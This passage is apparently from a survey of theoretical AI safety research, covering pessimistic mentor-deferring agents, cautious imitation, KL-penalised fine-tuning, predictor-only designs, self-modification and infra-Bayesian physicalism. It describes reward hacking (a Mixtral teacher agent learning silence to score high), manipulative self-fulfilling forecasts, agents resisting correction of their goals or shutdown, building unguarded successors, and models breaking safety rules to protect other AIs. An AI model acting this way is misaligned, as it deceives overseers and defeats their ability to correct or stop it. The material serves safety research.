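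The guarantee also covers attempts to tamper with rewards, such as the paper test in the magic-box argument. That argument assumes the agent loses little by running the test. But when L is large enough, a first test carries too much risk of −L forever, so the agent will never run it if the mentors never do.

### How large L has to be

Every extra bit in the description of E doubles the required L. The bound on the number of steps on which the safety check calls a mentor grows in proportion to L. The next table also gives this bound, again assuming a 1,000-bit environment and γ = 0.99.

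| K(E) | Smallest L that the theorem allows | Bound on safety calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 · 2^C | 71 million · 2^C |
| 20 bits | 1.05 million · 2^C | 73 billion · 2^C |
| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10^15 · 2^C | 7.8 × 10^19 · 2^C |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 · 2^C | 8.8 × 10^34 · 2^C |

A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text. A program that recognises a burning greenhouse from camera images would be far longer on an ordinary universal machine. A program must also be able to work out E from the actions and percepts alone. If the damage happens out of sight, the program has to infer it, and K(E) includes the knowledge of the world needed to do so.

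One way to shorten these descriptions is to use a universal machine that already contains a lot of knowledge. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, propose giving Solomonoff's predictor access to all the information its users already have, so that a program can refer to Shakespeare's *Hamlet* by its title instead of containing the text. Their proposal is meant for prediction, but the same change would reduce K(E) for disasters that people already know how to describe. The reduction would be smaller for the unknown disasters that motivated the 2020 agent.

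Golden Handcuffs improves on that agent because L depends only on the event, whereas the level of pessimism required in 2020 also depended on the complexity of the whole environment. The environment's complexity still affects the bound on safety calls, but only in proportion to its length in bits. The safety result also holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

### Useful novelties, mentors and successors

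A large L blocks good and bad events alike. If the agent could cure a plant disease with a simple treatment that no mentor has ever tried, the theorem prevents it from doing so. One demonstration may not be enough, either. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent can cause the nth occurrence of E only if

n · (log₂(n + 1))² > L · 2^(−K(E)−C).

If L is 1,000 times the minimum for the treatment, the mentors have to apply it 36 times before the agent can. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that they are safe.

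The agent is also only as safe as its mentors, who may have to deal with situations that the agent created. Suppose the agent fills the greenhouse with sacks of fertiliser through a series of ordinary deliveries. A mentor then takes over, switches on the heater as on any cold morning, and starts a fire. The theorem still holds because the mentor caused the fire, but the mentor alone would never have stored so much fertiliser. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers need to study how far mentors can avoid causing bad events when they take over after other policies have acted.

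This agent defers because its program overrides its planner, whereas the robot in the off-switch game defers because the person has information the robot lacks. The planner plans as if no mentor would ever take over, so it has no incentive to prevent a takeover, but it also doesn't prepare for one. It may start a job that is safe only if finished. Ebtekar and Cohen expect the design to be more robust than a shutdown button because the trigger is inside the agent and the mentor can redirect the agent or shut it down.

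Their last worry is that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the new one. The safety theorem gives some protection, since building a first successor is unprecedented. But if mentors write and run programs every day, there is a precedent for much of the work of building one. The theorem then helps only if a program short enough for the chosen L can distinguish a successor from ordinary software.

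### From theory to language-model agents

Nobody can run the Golden Handcuffs agent, because its predictions and values are incomputable. The 2020 paper describes a version that guards only against events a computer can recognise quickly, but that version is still far too slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope to adapt existing machine learning methods, because there is some evidence that neural networks approximate Solomonoff's preference for simple explanations. They say experiments are needed to find out whether any value of L gives an acceptable balance between safety and performance.

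This is part of the programme of AIXI Labs, a London-based non-profit whose core team is Wyeth, Hutter and Aram Ebtekar. It plans to develop mitigations inspired by Cohen's conservative agents and test the most promising ones in agents based on language models. It also wants to test whether the dangers the theory predicts, such as deception and power-seeking, appear in such agents. The founders think the mitigations will succeed only if alignment is fairly easy and superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive than they fear. They add that even an imperfect version would let them look for ways it fails.

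Nobody appears to have published a test of Golden Handcuffs. The 2026 paper contains only proofs, and AIXI Labs advertised a job that year for someone to build its capacity for experiments "essentially from scratch". The September paper by Ebtekar and colleagues mentions both cautious agents but leaves a more rigorous science of AI safety to future work.

That paper also describes the problem that a practical version would have to solve. Developers may train a model on safe responses, but those responses are also consistent with a "saferous" model, which is safe as long as some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition held throughout training, developers can't use the training data to tell a saferous model from a safe one. Many prompts that get around a language model's safeguards seem to work by breaking such a condition.

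The universal prior includes a hypothesis for every such condition, so the ideal agent becomes cautious when one first fails. A trained network is not guaranteed to become cautious in this way. It may give almost no probability to disasters unlike anything in its training data, and lowering the reward floor to −L would then hardly change its choices. Developers would have to train it to expect possible losses in unfamiliar situations and then check that this caution extends to situations they had not thought of.

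## Imitating people instead of maximising a stated goal (from 2021)

Golden Handcuffs and its predecessors still maximise a reward. An agent needs no reward if it predicts what a trusted person would do next and then does it. Solomonoff's method suits this task because every computable policy can serve as a hypothesis about the person. But the error bound for prediction doesn't apply directly, since an imitator's mistakes change what it has to predict next. If an agent copying a careful driver drifts off the road, it faces a situation it has never seen the driver handle.

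Earlier theory avoided this difficulty by assuming that the environment restarts, so that an imitator learning to drive would get a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda dropped this assumption in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Their imitator starts with no knowledge of the person it imitates, whom they call the demonstrator, but at any step it can ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

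### Acting on the lowest probability

Each step works as follows:

1. The imitator weights its models of the demonstrator by their prior and by how well they predicted the demonstrator's own choices.
2. It ranks the models and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The designer sets α, a small number.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
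4. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the imitator has two models of a gardener, who can either water the plants or wait.

| | Weight | Water | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Imitator's own choice | – | 60% | 10% |

With α at 0.1, the imitator keeps both models. It waters with probability 60%, waits with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%. If it asks and the gardener waters, model 1's weight rises to 69%. If the gardener waters the first five times the imitator asks, model 2's weight falls to 8% and the imitator drops model 2. From then on it follows model 1 and never asks again, even if model 2 was right.

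A smaller α makes this mistake less likely. If the correct model has prior weight w, the imitator keeps it forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If model 2 is correct, this lower bound is 75% when α is 0.1 and 99.75% when α is 0.001. While the correct model remains, the imitator is never more likely to choose a given action on its own than the demonstrator would be. A malign hypothesis about the demonstrator could then only make the imitator ask more often.

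### How often it asks and what it might cause

Write θ for the probability of asking at a given step and |A| for the number of possible actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12)/α³,

where the sum runs over all time steps. The sum is finite, so the probability of asking goes to 0. But the limit is 144,000 even in the gardener example with α at 0.1. If α shrinks in proportion to w, every extra bit in the description of the demonstrator's policy makes the limit about 16 times as large. As with the pessimistic agent of 2020, a long initial period of demonstrations would usually help.

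In a simulation, the imitator did much better than the bound suggests. It stood in for a travel agent who specifies four features of a restaurant for each of three fussy clients, and it had about half a million models to choose from. A client quit if the recommendations gave strong evidence that someone was getting their tastes wrong. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which included a request, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

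Asking can make rare actions slightly more common. If model 1 is correct, the gardener waits 10% of the time. The imitator waits 10% of the time without asking, and in another 3% of cases it asks and the gardener waits, for a total of 13%. If the imitator asks with probability θ, an action can become up to 1 + θ times as likely, and these factors compound over time.

The final theorem limits the imitator's effect on whole sequences of events, provided that the imitator keeps the correct model and that an action has the same results whoever chooses it. If the demonstrator would never cause an event, neither will the imitator. As an event's probability under the demonstrator goes to 0, so does its probability under the imitator, but the guaranteed rate is very slow. In the gardener example over 100 steps, the upper limit on the imitator's probability is below 1 only for events that the gardener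 would cause with probability below about one in 10^490.

All of this requires the set of models to include the demonstrator's exact policy, which the paper says is often unrealistic. The designer also has to estimate w to choose α.

### Keeping a reward maximiser close to an imitator

Developers of language models combine imitation with reward. They first train a network to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for departing from its original predictions. In the form that *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives, the trained policy π maximises

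E[U(π)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where U is the reward, π₀ is the original predictor and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions a that π takes. If the predictor gives an action a probability of 1/1,000 and the agent always takes it, the penalty is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). An action that the predictor considers impossible has an infinite penalty.

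*Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that this penalty fails when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a different problem, in the predictor. A Bayesian imitator with limited data can't rule out everything the person would never do, so it gives some of these actions a small probability, and a reward maximiser can seek them out.

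Their main theorem concerns the first occurrence of a simple event E, such as the greenhouse thermometer reading 40 degrees. For any model of the gardener, a slightly longer program behaves identically until that reading and then follows a plan that maximises reward. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the original's weight. As in the safety proof for Golden Handcuffs, the record so far can't reduce this share. Since every model has such a longer version, about a millionth of the mixture now predicts that the gardener will follow the plan. An agent that adopts the plan incurs a total penalty of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, for the rest of its life.

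In general, the penalty for a nearly optimal policy is at most

K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d bits,

where K is again Kolmogorov complexity, c is a number the program needs to find the policy, and d is a small constant. The program that reversed a person's answers after the brain recording ended had the same structure, but it mattered little there because its weight was tiny. It matters to an agent that searches for whichever unlikely behaviour earns the most.

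More training data hardly helps, because it affects the bound only by making simple events less likely to be new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of training. The theorem doesn't show that the low-penalty policy is harmful. That conclusion also needs the 2022 argument that an agent can secure nearly maximal reward only by taking control of it.

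### The silent teacher

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, in a conversation between a teacher and a student. The agent wrote the teacher's lines, and the original model wrote the student's. After each student reply, a separate program scored it from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received this score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (pieces of words).

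The usual per-token penalty was hard to tune, so the researchers built a network whose total divergence from the original model could not exceed a fixed budget. Three agents had a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, and four had 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which scores 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Most of the penalty came in the first few turns, because the original model readily continues a silence once it has begun. With 10 nats, the agent was only moderately successful at this. GPT-3.5 judged the original model a better teacher than the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent in 85%.

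A budget of 10 nats permits anything the original model would do once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that real teachers answer students with repeated silence even that often, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from the model of people. Lengthening the conversation at a fixed budget didn't make silence rarer, and at 20 nats it made silence more common. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

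The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising plans are simple in general, because silence is simple whatever the reward and just happened to earn a high reward here.

Their remedy is to measure the penalty against the cautious imitator of 2021. Suppose the gardener never uses a certain pesticide, and the models the imitator keeps assign its use probabilities of 0, 1% and 2%. An ordinary mixture would average these and allow the pesticide at a modest penalty. The cautious imitator takes the lowest, 0, which makes the penalty infinite. As long as the imitator keeps the correct model, this penalty is always at least as large as one measured against the gardener's true policy. Sometimes no action has an acceptable penalty, so the agent must be able to stop and ask.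 Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. The paper suggests approximating it with several networks, but expresses reluctance to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible.

### How far an imitator can surpass people

An agent that perfectly imitates a gardener is no better at gardening than the gardener. It may work faster or in many copies, but it won't find a cure that the gardener would never have found. This is a serious limitation if the agent was built to solve problems that people can't.

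A penalty budget lets the agent improve somewhat on the person it imitates. Guaranteeing an outcome that the imitator would produce with probability p uses ln(1/p) nats, so 20 nats are enough for any outcome with a probability of at least one in 485 million. The agent can then do as well as the person would on the best of several hundred million attempts. It can also cause any harm that the imitator would produce with at least that probability, so raising the limit on skill also raises the limit on harm. Cohen and colleagues expect their remedy to permit "decently-superhuman performance" and acknowledge that it may rule out stronger performance. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the Golden Handcuffs agent is less restricted because it maximises expected value on almost every step.

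A system that imitates people may also copy traits that nobody wants in a machine. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that models trained on human text may pick up human drives. This could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though this did not help achieve the user's goal.

### Predicting the world instead of a person

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a predictor that doesn't imitate people. Their "Scientist AI" has a world model, which generates causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of Y given X. Because it predicts the world rather than what people would say about it, human ability doesn't limit it.

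The proposal holds that an AI system can escape human control only if it combines intelligence, means of acting and goals. A system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program therefore has a goal, but a classifier trained only for accuracy has none. The classifier acquires a preference if its designers count one class twice as heavily. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals, and its only means of acting is to report probabilities.

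A user could still turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what someone with a certain goal would do and then carrying out the answers. The proposal therefore also uses the predictor as a guardrail, to estimate the probability that an answer, or another AI's action, will cause harm. The system blocks any whose probability exceeds a threshold.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed the theory further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. To keep the predictor from imitating its sources, they propose rewriting the training data so that a web page claiming X is recorded as the fact that its author claimed X. Whether X is true becomes a hidden variable, and the predictor has to estimate the probability that X is true. They state what this rewriting must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

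### Predictions that change what they predict

A predictor trained only for accuracy can still favour some outcomes if its forecasts influence them. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast. If the AI publishes probability p, the true probability becomes

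f(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is honest if it is still correct after publication, so that f(p) = p. The honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the AI receives the quadratic score, which is 2q − p² − (1 − p)², where q is the probability it gave to what actually happened. When forecasts have no influence, reporting one's true belief maximises this score. Here the results are different:

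| Forecast of a run | True probability after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The AI scores best by forecasting that a bank run is certain. That forecast is false, because a run is not certain, but it makes one very likely. The AI has no goal concerning banks. It makes this forecast because correct forecasts score higher when they are more confident, and a confident forecast of a run does the most to make itself true.

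Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never honest. A scoring rule can be designed to make the error arbitrarily small when there are two possible outcomes, but no scoring rule can do this in general when there are three or more. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors, so that making the outcome easier to predict would help a predictor's rival as much as the predictor itself.

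Another remedy is to change the training so that it doesn't reward influence. The trainer can hold the true probability fixed while correcting the forecast, then publish the new forecast and repeat. Training then settles on an honest forecast, but which one depends on the starting point. In the bank example, forecasts that start below 60% end at 10%, and those that start above 60% end at 90%. A run is likely in the second case, even though training didn't reward the predictor for causing one.

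### Whether the predictor has a goal

Bengio and colleagues adopt a similar separation. Their predictor learns from a fixed set of past data, and nothing that happens after a forecast is published affects the same round of training. The predictor treats publication as an action, so it can estimate how likely a run would be if we published 70%. Separate code then searches for a forecast that would remain correct once published. If there are several, it selects one by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as least expected harm. In the bank example, the code would publish 10%.

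The complete system has a preference between 10% and 90%, although the predictor does not. The goal is now in code that people wrote and can check, but they have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", though they think a guardrail can work with an imperfect one.

They also give a formal test for hidden preferences. The training process must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike, for any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. In their example, a marker on a line moves one step at a time, and the probability that it moves right equals the published forecast, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in this range makes itself accurate, so accuracy doesn't restrict which one the predictor gives. The predictor could steer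 the marker to position 5 by forecasting 3/4 when the marker is to the left of 5 and 1/4 when it is to the right.

A predictor that passes the test can't do this. Swapping left and right changes no prior probabilities, so if it forecasts 3/4 at position −3, it must forecast 1/4 at position 3. But the predictor could still steer the marker to 0, because that strategy is its own mirror image. The test therefore excludes many goals but not all of them, as the paper acknowledges. It applies to the training process, since a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

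The safety theorem asks how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R.

Randomly initialised networks can be grouped by how well they predict. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. The inequality follows from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small.

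Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a network with a hidden aim could make all 10,000 errors for a single reason, and the calculation can't be used to estimate how rare such networks are. They argue for small values of C and R but report no measurements, and they say that experiments could refute a small R but not establish it.

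The safety argument also depends on an ideal Bayesian predictor being safe behind the guardrail. But the paper suggests a prior that favours short descriptions, and under such a prior, malign hypotheses could make even the ideal predictor dangerous.

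## Agents that are part of the world they model (from 2021)

The bank forecast was hard to get right because publishing it changed the world it described. Any agent that people build faces a similar difficulty, since its computer, its memory and the code that holds its goal are all part of the world it acts in. None of AIXI's hypotheses includes AIXI itself, so it can't represent its computation or its objective as a physical thing that could break or change.

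The usual illustration is an anvil. Suppose AIXI runs on a computer in the greenhouse and controls an arm that could drop an anvil on that computer. A person would see that the computer makes the agent's choices, so destroying it would end them. AIXI can represent the end of its percepts, but it has no built-in reason to connect that end with the destruction of this computer. If it has never seen anything like a falling anvil, it may assign enough probability to a large reward that it drops the anvil.

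AIXI's defenders reply that it could learn to be careful. If its reward falls whenever the arm bumps the computer, the hypothesis that damage lowers reward is shorter than one that makes an exception for damage from anvils. AIXI might also work out that a machine in the greenhouse computes something close to its own policy, and protect it. People who believed in immaterial souls mostly looked after their bodies, but pain and fear helped them, and a designer would have to give AIXI an equivalent. Some dangers give no warning, but those threaten any learner. Nobody has proved that AIXI would destroy itself or that it would learn not to.

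*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two problems that a better theory would need to solve. The first is induction, in which an agent uses its sensors to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent. The second is interaction, in which the agent achieves goals in that universe. Even comparing agents becomes difficult, because Legg and Hutter could plug any policy into any environment and average the scores, but a universe that already computes one agent has no place to insert another.

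### Changing one's own goal

An agent inside the world may be able to rewrite its own utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Hutter, examines when it would want to. In the paper's model, each action includes a choice of the agent's next utility function or policy. Whether the agent would want to change its utility function depends on how it values the future.

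Suppose the greenhouse agent's present utility function assigns 0.7 per step to looking after the plants. The agent could install a new function that assigns 1 to every history. It would then have no reason to work, and the plants would die, an outcome to which the present function assigns 0.

| Type of agent | Function that judges the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
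|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | The new one | 0.7 | 1 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Realistic | The present one | The new one | 0.7 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to doing so, because it assumes that it will go on watering the plants whatever function it installs. If the new function took up less memory and this was worth 0.01, the agent would install it and accidentally let the plants die. AIXI's equation has the same flaw, since it assumes that the agent will maximise the same sum at every later step.

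Only the realistic agent reliably keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that an optimal agent of this type modifies itself only in ways that do not reduce utility, as measured by its current utility function. This formalises the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals. The proof assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and correctly predicts what its modified self would do. The result also applies to bad goals, so a realistic agent would resist attempts to correct a mistaken utility function, like the agent that foresaw the swap in the game with A and B.

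### Predicting one's own actions

A realistic agent needs a model in which its own later behaviour can change. The most direct way to give AIXI such a model is to let it predict its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter studied this version, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂… and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Researchers had usually assumed that it would fail, but had not proved this.

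Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose two programs are equally likely. In one, the agent waters the plants on 90% of days and the soil is good; in the other, it waters on 10% of days and the soil is poor. When joint AIXI considers watering today, the first program's probability rises from 50% to 90%, even though watering doesn't improve the soil. Ordinary AIXI treats actions as inputs that no hypothesis predicts, so the probability stays at 50%. Philosophers call joint AIXI's approach evidential decision theory.

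Wyeth and Hutter's main negative result concerns a very simple environment, in which each percept copies the previous action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never learns this pattern, and the product of the probabilities it gives to the actual percepts falls to 0. Ordinary AIXI can't fail in this way, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses.

The result concerns the worst case, since the proof uses incomputable action sequences chosen to make the predictor fail. Wyeth and Hutter consider this case because AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so the usual guarantees don't cover those choices. But joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence, and nobody knows whether it behaves well when it picks its own actions. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 partly solves the problem, because the predictor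 then learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

Another approach enlarges the set of hypotheses until it includes the agent. Researchers at Soares's institute did this in 2015 with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. When a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. An AIXI-like agent with such an oracle belongs to the same class as its hypotheses, so it can learn about its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a computer can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely. They think its main limitation is that it assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

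### Agents that recognise themselves in others

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a "universe" that describes the agent, how it learns and everything around it. A universe can therefore include a change in the agent's behaviour after an anvil falls. The work comes mainly from Google, and Hutter is a co-author.

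In a world with several agents, an ordinary agent that tries to predict another runs into a regress, because the other is also trying to predict it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents can form consistent predictions of one another. A preference for simplicity also leads these agents to expect others to resemble them. If describing each of two unrelated agents takes 1,000 bits, describing both takes 2,000. If the second agent is a copy of the first, perhaps 1,020 bits are enough, so a universe with the copy starts with 2^980 times the weight of one with two unrelated agents.

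This expectation can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose two agents each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. If an agent assigns probability q to the other making the same choice, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q). Cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. In standard game theory, defecting is always better, because one agent's choice has no effect on the other's.

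This is only a limited advance on the problem of goals. Meulemans and colleagues change what the agent believes about itself, but it still maximises a reward, and a more accurate model of its own hardware could help it find the reward channel. Kosoy's separate objection to reflective oracles is that many exist, and the agents understand each other only if they all use the same one, as though someone had designed them together.

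### From percepts to computations

The most developed proposal about the goals of such agents is infra-Bayesian physicalism (Kosoy and Appel, 2021). Actions and percepts are no longer central to the theory. Instead, the basic facts about the world are which computations it runs and what they output.

One of their reasons is that AIXI treats its own sensors as far too important. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel turns black. "All pixels are black" is a short description of a percept, so AIXI gives appreciable weight to a hypothesis in which black pixels change the laws of physics. A towel on a camera is extremely complicated to describe in terms of particles, so a physicalist agent would give such a hypothesis almost no weight. Ebtekar and Cohen rely on the same feature of AIXI to make the Golden Handcuffs agent cautious, so a physicalist agent would need some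 other source of caution.

**Sets of distributions.** An agent can't hold a complete description of a universe larger than itself, so none of its hypotheses will be exactly right. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel had developed earlier, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The agent judges each option by its worst expected loss over the set. Suppose a hypothesis specifies only that the chance of frost tonight is between 10% and 40%. For the greenhouse agent, frost means a loss of 1 and heating a loss of 0.3. Without heating, the worst expected loss is 0.4, so the agent turns on the heater. An agent that assumed a 25% chance of frost would leave it off. The physicalist agent has many such hypotheses and weights them with an ordinary simplicity prior.

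Each hypothesis covers physics and mathematics together, as pairs (y, x), where x is a physical state of the universe and y is a list of what every program outputs. Different hypotheses may describe x in different ontologies. The agent doesn't know y in advance because it can't run every program. Its own source code is one of the programs, so it can locate itself by finding where the universe runs that code.

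The **bridge transform** works out which programs a physical state depends on. It produces sets α of possible lists y such that we can replace the true list with any other list in α, without changing the physical state, and still satisfy the hypothesis. A program is running if all the lists in α agree on its output. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of 7 × 9. If some lists in α have 16 as the answer and others have 42, nothing in the universe depends on the answer, so nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

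**A utility over computations.** The agent's loss L(y, α) depends only on which programs run and what they output. Writing ζ(i) for the prior weight of hypothesis i, the loss of a policy π is

Σ{i} ζ(i) · max{θ} E_θ[L(y, α)],

where θ ranges over the distributions that the bridge transform allows for hypothesis i when the agent's code follows π. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest total.

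### A world with two programs

Kosoy illustrates the idea with an agent that can be in a red room or a green room. Program R is the agent's decision after seeing red, and program G is its decision after seeing green. Each program outputs 0 or 1, so there are four possible lists of outputs. The world contains one display, and the four hypotheses below differ in what it shows.

| What the display shows | Reading | Lists (R, G) that fit | Programs running |
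|---|---|---|---|
| R's output | 1 | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | R |
| G's output | 1 | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | G |
| Both outputs | 1 and 1 | (1, 1) | Both |
| Always 1 | 1 | All four | Neither |

In the first row, changing G's output leaves the display correct, but changing R's output makes it incorrect. The world therefore runs R, and nothing in it requires G. The second row shows the reverse.

The link between a program and the world may also be imperfect. Suppose the display matches R's output 90% of the time, so it reads 1 with probability 90% if the output is 1 and 10% if the output is 0. These two distributions overlap by 20%, so, by a result Kosoy and Appel prove, the probability that R is not running is at most 20%.

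The example also shows why a single distribution over y isn't enough. An agent certain of R's output has only one possible value to consider, so every list in α agrees and R always counts as running. Asking whether a universe runs a program therefore makes sense only if the agent is uncertain about the program's output.

### What happens to the problem of ontology

Physicalist agents all have the same kind of loss function, whatever physics they come to believe, so an agent's goal stays defined if it discovers quantum mechanics. The designer writes a program that simulates the physics in which the valued thing is defined, and the agent checks whether the real universe runs that simulation. Kosoy and Appel work this out for gliders, the small moving patterns in Conway's Game of Life, and sketch a version for the diamond maximiser. They leave open what to do if the physics that defines diamond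 involves chance.

The designer no longer has to find a tomato inside an unlabelled program, but still has to write down a program for one. On this theory, a thing exists if its computation runs anywhere in any form, so a detailed enough simulation of a greenhouse contains real tomatoes. An agent told to produce tomatoes could therefore meet its goal by filling a data centre with simulated ones. This resembles the agent that rescued a princess in Super Mario, except that here the theory counts the result as a success. A designer who wants tomatoes that people can eat therefore has to include the people in the goal.

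Dropping an anvil on the agent's computer now has a clear meaning, because it stops the world from running the agent's program on any later input. But there is no obvious physicalist counterpart to Hutter's AIXI. Kosoy and Appel couldn't define a perfect agent, so they instead score agents by how rarely a random policy does as well. If the logarithm in their formula has base 2, a score of 20 means that about one random policy in a million does as well as the agent.

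### The monotonicity principle

The original bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but not that it isn't. If a set of lists passes the test, so does every smaller set, and a smaller set means more programs are running. Kosoy and Appel accepted this because a closer look at the world might always reveal further computations.

Combined with worst-case reasoning, this restricts which preferences the agent can have. Suppose program G involves suffering, and the designers assign a loss of 0.2 to a world that runs only R and 0.9 to one that runs both. If the display shows R's output, the transform also allows for G running somewhere unseen. The worst-case loss is therefore 0.9, the same as in a world that certainly runs both, so the agent gains nothing by stopping G.

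In general, the agent behaves as if running more programs could never make things worse, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Under this principle, the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world is never bad, however miserable its inhabitants. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, extra copies of itself are never harmful and death is the worst outcome. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down.

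People can easily imagine worlds worse than nothing, and Kosoy later called this the strongest objection to the theory. The 2021 paper offered several replies. The one it presented as most plausible was that people are not perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make them so. Another was that no agent can be sure what follows death, so a preference for death might reflect a belief about an afterlife. The paper also considered accepting the consequences. None of these replies would let a designer tell an agent to prevent a simulation of suffering.

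*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a mathematical solution that Kosoy had found. Its "conservative" bridge transform starts from the largest sets that pass the test, so a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. In the example, a world whose display shows R's output now has a loss of 0.2, and the agent has a reason to stop G.

The new transform is also odd, because a change in the agent's knowledge can change whether a program counts as running, even when nothing physical has changed. In a universe with only one possible physical state, a program counts as not running if the agent knows nothing about its output, but as running if the agent becomes certain that the output is 1. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel worried that a repair of this kind would interfere with learning. Ogren describes the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap, because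 nobody has proved that a physicalist agent would come to perform well.

### Finding the user among the programs

The theory still leaves the designer to write the loss function. In 2022, Kosoy proposed that the agent should find it by examining the people who built it. The first version, PreDCA, stands for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", where a precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from running. Kosoy later revised the plan as physicalist superimitation and then renamed it computational superimitation. It remains an informal sketch with these steps:

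1. The bridge transform identifies the programs that the universe runs.
2. A measure of agency picks out those that pursue goals.
3. The AI identifies its user as the agent with which it has a short, direct causal loop when it first starts. For example, the user reads its screen while it watches the user through a camera.
4. The AI infers the user's utility function and pursues it with more computing power than the user has.

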